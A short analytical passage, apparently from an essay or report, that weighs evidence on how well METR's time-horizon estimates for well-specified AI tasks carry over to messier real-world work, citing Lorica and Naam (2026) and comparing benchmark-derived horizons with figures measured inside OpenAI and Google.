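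METR limits its estimate to "well-specified" tasks and makes no claim about others, so it does not weight all tasks equally. AP (2026) omitted this restriction when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and it is unclear how far the finding applies to more complex real-world work.

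Some evidence suggests that models do less well on messier work than their benchmark scores suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from ECI scores with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the ECI estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little trust, because converting an index into a time horizon adds its own errors and the companies' tasks differ from METR's.

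A constant ratio would also be compatible with equally fast progress on both kinds of work. If both horizons double at the same rate, one stays 33 times as long as the other. Naam makes a more informative observation: OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's benchmark predicted. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, but it suggests that gains on well-specified tasks have only partly spread to messier work.
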